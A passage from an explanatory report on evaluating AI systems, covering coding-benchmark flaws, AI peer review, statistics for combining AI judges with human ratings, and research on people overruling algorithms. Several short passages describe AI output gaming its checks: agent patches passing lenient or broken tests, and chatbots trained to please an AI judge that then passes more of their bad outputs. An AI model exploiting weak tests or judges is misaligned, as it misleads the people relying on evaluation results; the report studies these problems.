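Across the study's five models, the acceptance rate was on average 35 points below the test score before adjusting for inconsistency and 24 points below it afterwards. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

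They gave three main reasons. Some patches were of poor quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Some solved the problem but broke other parts of the program. Others didn't solve the problem, which the tests should have caught. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 4 Opus failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional patches that passed had quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Claude models.

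METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a first review. Better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally run, although METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. The models are also old; the newest, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from September 2025.

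A test score doesn't become a better guide to what maintainers want just because better models write better patches. In METR's data, test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate. The evidence that the gap is widening is weak, though. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a margin of error several times larger.

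Automation could close part of the gap. Programs already check formatting, and a developer could give an AI judge the project's conventions and ask whether a patch follows them. Whether the gap lasts depends on how well this works, which METR's 2025 report treats as an open question. But maintainers set part of the standard, because they will have to read and repair the code for years. Whether the code is too wordy depends partly on what they find easy to work with. METR notes that their standards may shift as agents write and review more of the code. If agents eventually do most of the repairs, a patch that people find hard to read may no longer be a bad one.

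### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also reject good work. Suppose the task is to write a function that reports an error when a file is missing, and a hidden test checks for the exact words "File not found". A function that reports "No such file" meets the requirement but fails the test. But if the only test uses a file that exists, a function that never reports errors will pass.

Both faults are common in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Besides tests that are too strict or too lenient, the audit found task descriptions that left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation that other developers use the benchmark.

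In eight months, the best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70%. The model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps because the tests were too lenient or because it guessed an unwritten requirement. A high score on this benchmark therefore partly measures something other than programming.

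AI did much of the work of finding these faults. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents then ran the tests, read the surrounding code and examined failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed a view before they saw the automated analysis. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249.

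The largest disagreement was about tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents named it in 4.1%. To notice a missing test, a reviewer has to imagine a wrong program that would pass, and the engineers may be better at that. Nobody knows how many tasks are actually broken, so the engineers may also have been too suspicious. They looked only at tasks the filter had flagged, so everyone could have missed faults in the other 445.

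OpenAI concludes that experienced developers should write benchmarks from scratch, and that models now make faults in benchmarks much easier to find. People would then write the tests and models would check them for mistakes, which reverses the usual arrangement of people checking models.

### AI reviewers at a scientific conference

Scientific papers mix claims that a machine could check, such as the result of a calculation, with claims it can't, such as whether a question deserves attention. Journals and conferences rely on peer review, in which other researchers criticise a paper and advise on whether to publish it. Reviewers are in short supply. AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before.

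*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference responded. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one AI review, labelled as such, and at least two human reviews. The system examined each paper in five stages, from its framing of the problem to its significance. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. Generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper. These reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

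Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, rating statements about individual reviews from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The AI reviews scored better than the human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the reader hadn't considered (0.61). They scored worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

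Among committee members, 47% agreed the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the review changed their view of the paper.

The survey was voluntary, and everyone knew which reviews came from AI. Authors whose papers were rejected could blame the human reviewers' scores, but the AI gave no scores, which may have made its criticism easier to accept. However, Biswas and colleagues found that authors rated the AI reviews as more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected.

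### Why studies of AI reviewers disagree

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reaches a more sweeping conclusion. King and Worthington took 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen academics to review colleagues' work, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same drafts. GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews with their sources hidden. It ranked the AI review higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the aspect of the paper. The AI reviews also contained incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews. Former journal editors who judged a sample also preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of cases, according to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026).

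Authors in another survey preferred human reviews to AI reviews. Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026), in *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, sent life scientists an AI review of a paper that people had already reviewed. The 109 who rated both thought the human reviews were more insightful and better at finding the most relevant gaps, but rated the two about equally for clarity and politeness. Most wanted to use AI to check their own papers before submission, and few wanted journals to rely mainly on AI reviews.

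| Study | Source of the AI reviews | Who judged them | Blind? | Preferred reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | System built for the conference | Authors and committee members | No | AI on 6 of 9 criteria |
| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 and former editors | Yes | AI |
| Lemberger and colleagues | qed 1.0 | Authors | No | Human on 5 of 7 qualities |

The studies conflict partly because they compared different things. Lemberger and colleagues compared one AI review with the combined comments of about three people. Suppose each person finds 40% of a paper's problems, independently of the others, and an AI reviewer finds 60%. The AI finds more than any one person, but the three people together find 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Lemberger and colleagues also tested an early version of their AI tool, and a newer one might have done better. Two of the three researchers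 founded the company that makes the tool, so their result in favour of human reviewers is more believable.

The judges also differed. Authors know their papers best, but they may prefer the review that asks for less work. Editors have no such stake, but the bioinformatician Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that King and Worthington's editors had not read the papers closely enough to assess a review's scientific depth. He also points out that no study has tested AI reviews under normal journal rules, where authors must answer every comment. Under those rules, a long list of minor points creates much more work than it does for an author who can ignore it.

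Li objects to GPT-5.5 as a judge on the grounds that AI models think alike. He takes this from *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), which studied AI reviewers, not AI judges of reviews. For 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, different AI reviews of the same paper resembled one another more than human reviews did. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and at 0.15 with people's. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

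If Claude and GPT-5.5 both miss a weakness in a paper, GPT-5.5 won't mark Claude's review down for missing it. King and Worthington used a judge from a different company, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to see whether style explained the preference, and checked the reviews' claims against the papers. These precautions wouldn't reveal a weakness that both models miss, so the editors' verdicts matter more than so few verdicts normally would.

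Other studies with human judges also favour AI, though less strongly. *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used 40 papers submitted to a cardiology journal. According to King and Worthington, two editors who didn't know which reviews were written by AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. In *CMU Paper Reviewer*, scientists judged each comment in a review separately. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human reviewer on 49% of papers and the worst on 73%, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the best on only about 30%. This evidence suggests that a good AI review is often better than one person's, but it doesn't yet show that AI could replace a panel.

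### Independent reviewers

A panel is useful because its members notice different things. Baumann and colleagues accept that human reviewers are inconsistent, citing experiments at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, in which other reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. But human reviewers' mistakes partly cancel out, whereas AI reviewers tend to make the same ones. Authors can also exploit the preferences that AI reviewers share. When Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers without adding new results, AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale, at a cost of about 25 cents a paper.

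They also report that human scores predict ICLR's decisions better than AI scores do. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who made the decisions saw the scores and only about a fifth of the reviews came from AI, so human scores were bound to influence the outcome more. Agreement on scores also depends on how developers set up the system. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), the scores of an AI reviewer from Stanford, calibrated on earlier ICLR reviews, match one person's scores roughly as closely as a second person's do.

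Reviews can become less varied even if a journal keeps its human reviewers. *More Versus Better* (2026) found that AI-generated writing in reviews at *Organization Science* covered a narrower range of topics than human writing. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* explains how an editor could make this worse by sending the same AI assessment to both reviewers. The reviewers may then investigate the same areas and repeat the same mistakes, so the editor learns less from the second review. Giving the assessment to only one reviewer can keep the benefit of AI assistance while the other investigates independently.

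### Finding errors and judging significance

Biswas and colleagues tested what their system could detect by planting 783 flaws in published papers and having a model decide whether each review identified the flaw. They compared the full system with a single prompt to the same kind of model.

| Planted flaw | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical or technical correctness | 61% | 76% |
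| Experiments and evaluation | 52% | 75% |
| Framing of the problem | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

The system was best at finding flaws that a calculation or a close reading can expose, and worst at finding flaws in significance. Its dedicated significance stage found 53% of the significance flaws, some of which the final review left out. This weakness matches the most frequent complaint in the survey's written comments, that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. But the table doesn't include human reviewers, so it can't show that they would have found more.

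Human reviewers have an unimpressive record of judging significance. Baumann and colleagues mention a follow-up of accepted NeurIPS papers that found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations. Citations are a crude measure, and looking only at accepted papers leaves out the weakest submissions, where scores may be more informative. Still, nobody has shown that people judge significance well, only that authors and reviewers think AI does it worse.

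How much the weakness matters depends on what the review is for. A researcher who wants to improve a draft can use the AI's list of errors and ignore its judgment of how much each one matters. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI can do this job but argues that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor. An editor with room for one of two correct papers gets little help from a list of errors, because the choice depends on which paper's question matters more.

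Part of that judgement is a forecast of whether other researchers will use the result, which can eventually be checked. The rest concerns what a field ought to work on, and researchers disagree about that even when they agree on the facts. An AI reviewer could learn to predict which papers researchers will value, much as an AI judge predicts what searchers want. A conference could test those predictions by publishing some papers that the AI ranked low and seeing, a few years later, whether anybody had built on them.

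## How many human judgements are still needed, and does letting people overrule the machine help?

A conference can check its AI reviewer on a sample by publishing a few papers the AI ranked low and seeing how they fare. Similarly, any organisation that leaves most of its grading to an AI judge can have people grade a random sample of items and use their grades to correct the judge's average. It can also have people review the judge's verdicts one at a time and overrule those they think are wrong. Sampling is better understood, because there are formulas for how many human judgements it requires.

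### Correcting the whole from a part

Kim proposes a two-stage design that keeps the human ratings developers usually discard. The AI judge rates every item, people rate a random part, and the gap between the two on that part corrects the average for the whole. Survey statisticians have long used this method. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it to many other statistics and to predictions from any machine-learning system. For a simple average, the estimate is

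corrected average = AI average on all items − (AI average − human average) on the sampled items

Say an AI judge passes 82% of 2,000 chatbot answers. Doctors grade a random 100 of them and pass 71, while the judge passed 80 of the same 100. The judge is therefore too lenient by 9 points, and the corrected pass rate is 82 − 9, or 73%. The doctors' grades alone would have given 71%. The corrected figure is higher because the judge passed 80% of the sample but 82% of all the answers, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than the rest.

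The correction doesn't require knowing why the judge makes mistakes, because the human-rated sample measures their effect directly. It therefore removes bias whether the judge is good or poor, but a better judge saves more human ratings.

### Working out the sample size

Kim's formula uses these quantities:

- **n\*** is the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without an AI judge.
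- **N** is the number of items the AI judge rates.
- **n** is the number of those items that people rate too, and **π** is the share n/N.
- **σ²** is the variance of the human ratings, which measures how much they differ from item to item.
- **ρ²** is the share of that variance that the AI ratings predict. It is the square of the correlation between the human ratings and the best prediction of them from the AI ratings.

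The derivation takes four steps.

1. The average of n\* human ratings has a variance of σ²/n\*. The two-stage design has to match this.
2. If people rated all N items, the variance would be σ²/N.
3. People rate only some of the items, so predictions have to fill the gaps. The predictions miss a part of the variance equal to σ²(1 − ρ²), and there are (1 − π)/π unrated items for every rated one. This adds (1/N) × ((1 − π)/π) × σ²(1 − ρ²).
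4. Setting the sum of steps 2 and 3 equal to step 1 and dividing by σ² gives

1/n\* = (1/N)[1 + ((1 − π)/π)(1 − ρ²)]

In Kim's example, a researcher wants the precision of 200 human ratings, has an AI judge with ρ² = 0.7 and can afford 2,000 AI ratings. If π is the share of those 2,000 items that people also rate, the researcher needs 10 = 1 + 0.3 × (1 − π)/π, where 10 is 2,000/200 and 0.3 is 1 − ρ². This gives π = 1/31, so people have to rate about 65 items instead of 200.

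Each additional AI rating helps less than the one before. As N grows, the number of human ratings needed falls toward a minimum of n\*(1 − ρ²), which here is 200 × 0.3, or 60. The table applies the formula to other judges, again for the precision that 200 human ratings would give.

| ρ² | Human ratings with 400 AI ratings | With 2,000 AI ratings | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 197 | 195 | 194 |
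| 0.50 | 133 | 105 | 100 |
| 0.70 | 92 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 11 | 10 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the fallback view predicts, fewer human ratings are needed as the judge improves. With ρ² = 0.95, one doctor could supply the required ten or eleven in an afternoon. But the number needed falls to zero only if the AI ratings predict the human ones perfectly, and checking how well they do so requires human ratings.

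The floor is partly due to disagreement among human raters. If doctors often disagree about the same answer, no judge can reliably predict the grade a particular doctor will give, so ρ² stays below 1 even for a judge that predicts the average opinion perfectly. Some of the remaining human ratings then only average out the noise in the doctors' grades.

In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit for leaderboards where people vote for the better of two models' answers. If voters' preferences vary and the share of votes on a pair of models falls to zero, no well-behaved method can estimate that pair's win rate with the usual precision, even if it also uses an AI judge. A less precise estimate may still be possible. They also show that a perfect judge would remove the need for votes, but consider this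 unrealistic because human preferences are noisy.

The number of human ratings needed doesn't depend on how many answers a chatbot gives. The same 65 ratings would be enough for a chatbot that gives two thousand answers a year or two billion, so the share of answers that people read can fall almost to zero without any improvement in the judge. The number needed can still be large. With 200 human ratings, a developer can measure a pass rate near 50% to within about 7 percentage points. Measuring it to within 1 point takes about 9,600 human ratings, or 2,900 with the help of a judge whose ρ² is 0.7. A developer who wants separate results for each language or group of users needs a separate sample for each.

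### High agreement can save very little

Developers usually report how often a judge agrees with people, but the number of human votes it saves depends on ρ², the square of the correlation between its judgements and theirs. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged 5,360 comparisons between an older version of GPT-4 and other chatbots, and agreed with human voters on 72% of them. The correlation was only 0.18, which makes ρ² about 0.03. A researcher using GPT-5.2's judgements would still need about 193 human votes to get the precision of 200. The older model won 76% of the comparisons, so a judge that always chose it would have agreed with people 76% of the time without reducing the number of human votes needed.

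The value of ρ² also depends on whose ratings the judge predicts. In Narayanan's study, an AI judge predicted experts' ratings far better than crowdworkers'. Matching the precision of 200 ratings would take a minimum of roughly 126 to 163 expert ratings, depending on which quality they rate, or at least 199 crowdworker ratings. The formula can't show which panel to use, because Kim's method treats the human ratings as the gold standard. If a confident style misleads all the raters, the correction will move an accurate AI average towards their mistake.

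### Judges that are no better than the system they grade

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, ask how high ρ² can be when a judge grades a model at least as capable as itself. They prove that it can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can save at most half of the trusted labels. The proof makes four assumptions:

1. Every answer is either good or bad, and the judge either passes or fails it.
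2. The answers that receive trusted labels are a random sample.
3. The estimate must be correct on average, whatever mistakes the judge makes.
4. The judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are.

The table shows why a high rate of agreement doesn't help. A model gives 1,000 answers, 900 good and 100 bad. The first three judges each grade 900 of the 1,000 correctly, so they are right as often as the model, while the last grades 980 correctly. The final column gives the fewest trusted labels that, combined with the judge's grades, could match the precision of 200 trusted labels alone.

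| Good answers the judge fails | Bad answers it passes | Agreement | ρ² | Labels still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 90% | 0.20 | 160 |
| 90 | 10 | 90% | 0.39 | 122 |
| 100 | 0 | 90% | 0.44 | 111 |
| 20 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 37 |

The third judge fails 200 answers, including every bad one, but only half of those 200 are bad. When a judge never passes a bad answer, ρ² is the share of the answers it fails that are bad, multiplied by the share of good answers it passes. Here that is 0.5 × 0.89, or 0.44. If such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, at most half of the answers it fails are bad, so ρ² can't exceed one half.

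In experiments with multiple-choice questions and with the MT-Bench comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that judges usually saved less than half the labels, and often much less. The exceptions were mainly strong models judging much weaker ones.

The limit matters most for newly released models, since the newest model may well be better than any judge available to grade it. Developers can escape the limit by making the judge's task easier than the model's. If a judge makes one-fifth as many mistakes as the model, the maximum saving under Dorner and colleagues' bound rises from twofold to tenfold. An expert-written rubric or reference answer can help, though writing it takes some of the expert's time.

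Another way around the limit is to accept a small bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to set plausible bounds on the judge's error rates, which keeps a small sample from producing extreme estimates. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that also grouped answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce, but they are too small to make those labels unnecessary.

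Dorner and colleagues' proof doesn't require the trusted labels to come from people. They could be test results or medical outcomes, and where these are available, the proof supports a continuing need for outside evidence, not for human opinion. The proof also applies when crowdworkers stand in for experts. If a crowd's majority verdict is no more accurate than the model it grades, using it can't reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

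### Why old corrections go wrong

Measuring an AI judge's mistakes on one version of a product and applying the same correction to later versions can make comparisons between them less accurate. Jiapeng Li (2026) tested this in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* on 20 pairs of related coding agents, such as one agent running on an older and a newer model. Three AI judges assessed the agents' patches, and software tests supplied the reference results. When Li used error rates from the old version to correct the judges' verdicts on the new one, the error in comparing the two rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

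Correcting a judge's results with old error rates fails when the judge starts passing a larger share of bad outputs, as with a chatbot trained to please its judge. It can even be worse than no correction. Suppose half of the patches from both the old and new versions of a coding system are good, and the judge passes 90% of the good ones, but it passes 30% of the old version's bad patches and 40% of the new version's. The uncorrected pass rate rises by 5 points even though the patches are no better, and correcting with the old error rates increases this false gain to about 8 points.

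The judges in Li's study accepted failed patches more often when the patches came from more capable agents. Some of the increase in error may also have come from chance errors in the estimated rates, which the correction magnifies. Labelling new outputs from both versions addresses either problem, but AI judges reduced this work only slightly. With 80 labelled tasks, using a judge narrowed the margin of error by only 5%. Two versions of an agent tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few tasks where they differ.

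An outdated value of ρ² does less damage than an outdated correction. If a researcher plans for ρ² = 0.7 and the true value is 0.4, the 65 human ratings in Kim's example give the precision of about 106 ratings instead of 200. The estimate is less precise than planned, but new human ratings still correct the judge's bias.

### Which items should people rate?

People's time is most useful where the judge predicts their ratings badly. Kim works through a case with 500 items of each of two kinds, where the judge's ρ² is 0.8 for the first kind and 0.3 for the second. People can match the precision of 200 human ratings by rating as few as 94 items, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. By the same formula, rating equal shares of both kinds would take about 101, so the best split saves only about seven ratings. A bad split, such as 150 of the first kind and 45 of the second, takes more than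 twice as many ratings as the best one to reach the same precision.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) recommend starting with a simpler method, in which the evaluator sorts the answers into ten groups by AI score and has people rate the same share of each group. The evaluator then averages the human ratings within each group and weights each average by the group's size. On three sets of human preferences and the answers of 19 question-answering systems, adding the best statistical correction of the kind they tested reduced the average squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

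Assigning more people to the groups where the judge seems unsure sometimes helped more, but it could also increase the error, because a judge can be confident about answers on which people's ratings vary widely. In the Rwandan study of medical advice, for example, a developer who used the judges' marks to decide what people should check would probably have assigned hardly anyone to demographic bias, which every judge got wrong.

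### Clinicians against statistical rules

Having people check a sample of answers corrects the machine's average score but leaves its individual verdicts unchanged. In Kim's example, people read only 65 of the 2,000 answers. If one answer in a thousand is dangerous, the sample has only about a 6% chance of including one. An organisation that wants to catch individual mistakes has to review individual verdicts, and reviewers can make those verdicts worse as well as better.

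Psychologists studied this problem decades before language models existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which experts and statistical rules predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or a return to crime. A statistical rule combines a few facts about a person in a fixed way. Meehl counted between 16 and 20 usable studies, depending on how strictly they were selected, and in all but one the rule did about as well as the experts or better. By 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl could cite nearly 100 such comparisons, with almost the same result throughout.

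William Grove and colleagues (2000) analysed 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. The rules were about 10% more accurate than the experts on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the rules were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in 6% to 16%. The experts' level of experience didn't change the pattern, and they did relatively worse when they had also interviewed the person. Apparently they put too much weight on the extra information from the interview.

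Dawes and colleagues also describe a 1984 study by Dano Leli and Susan Filskov in which clinicians had to recognise progressive brain damage from intelligence tests. The clinicians could see the rule's result and decide whether to follow it.

| Who decided | Correct without the rule's result | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Less experienced clinicians | 63% | 68% |
| Experienced clinicians | 58% | 75% |
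| The rule alone | 83% | |

Both groups improved when they saw the result, but both would have done better still by always following it.

These studies support deferring to an AI judge only where somebody has measured its accuracy on the task and found it higher than the reviewers'. Researchers fitted most of the rules to known outcomes, such as who returned to prison, and then tested them on similar cases. But developers often give an AI judge a rubric and compare it only with human opinion.

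### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known example of when to overrule a rule. A rule predicts, with 90% confidence, that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the rule, because broken legs are too rare for the rule to include and the effect of this one is obvious.

An AI judge can face broken-leg cases too. If a regulator withdrew a drug this morning, a reviewer who has heard the news should overrule a judge that approves an answer recommending it. The South African specialists who knew a stroke patient's age had a similar advantage over the AI judges. A developer can often give the judge such facts, but only after a person notices that they matter.

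Most cases are less clear, and the better the judge, the more selective a reviewer has to be. A judge that is right on 90% of answers gives nine correct verdicts for every wrong one, so a reviewer improves accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong verdict as a correct one. If the judge is right on 98%, they have to be more than 49 times as likely. The table compares two reviewers on 1,000 pass-or-fail verdicts. The bold reviewer overrules 70% of wrong verdicts and 30% of correct ones, and the cautious reviewer overrules 40% and 2%.

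| Judge alone | Reviewer | Wrong verdicts put right | Correct verdicts spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Bold | 70 | 270 | 70% |
| 90% | Cautious | 40 | 18 | 92% |
| 98% | Bold | 14 | 294 | 70% |
| 98% | Cautious | 8 | 20 | 97% |

The cautious reviewer, equally skilled in both cases, improves the first judge's accuracy and slightly lowers the second's. But accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Suppose the eight corrections stop dangerous answers and the 20 wrongly overturned verdicts block harmless ones. The review is then worthwhile if letting through a dangerous answer does more than about two and a half times as much harm as blocking a harmless one.

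### Overruling too often and too seldom

Dawes and colleagues concluded that clinicians find too many exceptions. Almost every case has some unusual feature, and an expert can nearly always explain why it matters. Experts may also never learn how the cases they overruled would have turned out, so they have little chance to become more selective.

People also judge machines harshly for visible mistakes. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), participants who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than a person. The same researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting reviewers make small changes to a machine's verdicts may therefore lead them to reject fewer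 outright.

People who overrule an algorithm at work often get worse results. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 companies that used a test to rank applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's ranking ended up with employees who left sooner. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, but the other 10% did better. Letting that 10% overrule the algorithm could therefore be better than always following it, provided that a court can identify them from their records.

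In other settings, people defer too much to the machine. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. Reviewers like these would leave many of an automated judge's mistakes in place, especially those that look plausible.

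People seem to defer to machines too much or too little depending on who they are and what they have seen. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that laypeople gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and this reduced their accuracy. An organisation therefore can't assume that hiring experts as reviewers will prevent both errors.

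### When people and AI work together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. The results varied considerably between experiments.

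| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Across the experiments, when people were better than the AI, combining the two beat people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, as evaluation does. Results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something.

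This is strong evidence for the fallback view where AI judges have become more accurate than the available raters, because adding those raters as reviewers will tend to lower accuracy. It is a limited guide to current practice, since the experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, before most work with modern chatbots. The comparison is also strict, because an organisation may not know in advance whether its people or its AI judge will do better on a new task. Combining them may still be safer than relying on the wrong one, even if the combination is never the most accurate option.

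Later experiments with language models gave similar results. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) had 50 doctors diagnose difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a second trial (2025), 92 doctors made treatment decisions, and those with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, about the same as GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 is now old, and neither trial trained doctors extensively in when to rely on it. But even with the newer GPT-5-mini, Xu and colleagues' best method for combining the model's answers with laypeople's added less than half a point to the model's accuracy.

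Few studies have tested people who review an AI judge's verdicts on other AI systems. Clarke and Dietz describe two hybrids that the organisers of TREC 2024 tried. In one, the AI judge filtered passages before people graded them, and in the other, people revised the judge's grades. Neither brought the results noticeably closer to those of fully manual grading than the judge alone did. There was little room for improvement, since the judge's overall ranking was already close to the manual one.

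### Dividing the cases

People and AI may do better if they handle different cases. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists an AI system's predictions, the patient's history, both or neither. On average, the histories improved the diagnoses but the predictions didn't. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgements, although both were based on the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist assisted by AI. The benefit from the histories fits Meehl's example, since they contained facts the AI didn't have.

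In a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, an AI system scored the mammograms of about 53,000 women for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with low scores and two read those with high scores, with the AI marking suspicious areas. In a control group of similar size, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, and radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group. The trial shows that a well-designed combination of AI and radiologists can beat the usual human practice. No group was screened by AI alone, so we can't tell how much the radiologists in the AI group contributed.

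A company can check whether its reviewers help by taking, say, 100 verdicts they overruled and asking independent specialists to judge the same answers without knowing what the AI judge or the reviewer decided. If the specialists side with the reviewers on fewer than half, the overruling is lowering accuracy, at least by the specialists' standard. The company could then let only reviewers with good records overrule the judge, or require reviewers to name a fact that the judge didn't have. It would also need to sample verdicts that reviewers left alone, because the first 100 can't reveal mistakes that the judge and the reviewers both missed.

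## Can an automated evaluator earn trust or be held accountable?

A company may find that its reviewers make an AI judge's verdicts less accurate and still want to keep them, so that customers trust the verdicts and somebody answers for the mistakes. Arguments for doing so often combine three claims:

- People are better than machines at judging whether something deserves trust.
- People will accept a verdict only if a person stands behind it.
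- Only a person can answer for a verdict.

Each claim could be true while the others are false. For instance, patients might refuse to believe a highly accurate AI judge even if a hospital takes full responsibility for its verdicts.

### Relying and trusting

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, which gives them the power to let you down. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, by contrast, could rely on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

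By this definition a patient can trust a doctor but can only rely on a thermometer or an AI judge. The difference matters because a doctor who feels goodwill toward the woman with the sore knee will look for dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rubric. A developer can train an AI judge to do the same, but the patient then depends on the developer's care and skill.

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen argues that trusting something means using it without stopping to ask whether it will work, and that trust does not require goodwill. Climbers trust their ropes in this sense, and a rope that snaps can seem to betray them because they had made it part of how they act. People need this attitude because nobody has time to question everything.

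On Nguyen's account, people can trust an AI judge, but doing so means they have stopped checking it. Developers trust a judge in this way when they compare it with human ratings once and then discard the ratings. Whether that trust is justified depends on how reliable the judge is on the cases it now grades.

### How a layperson can choose an expert

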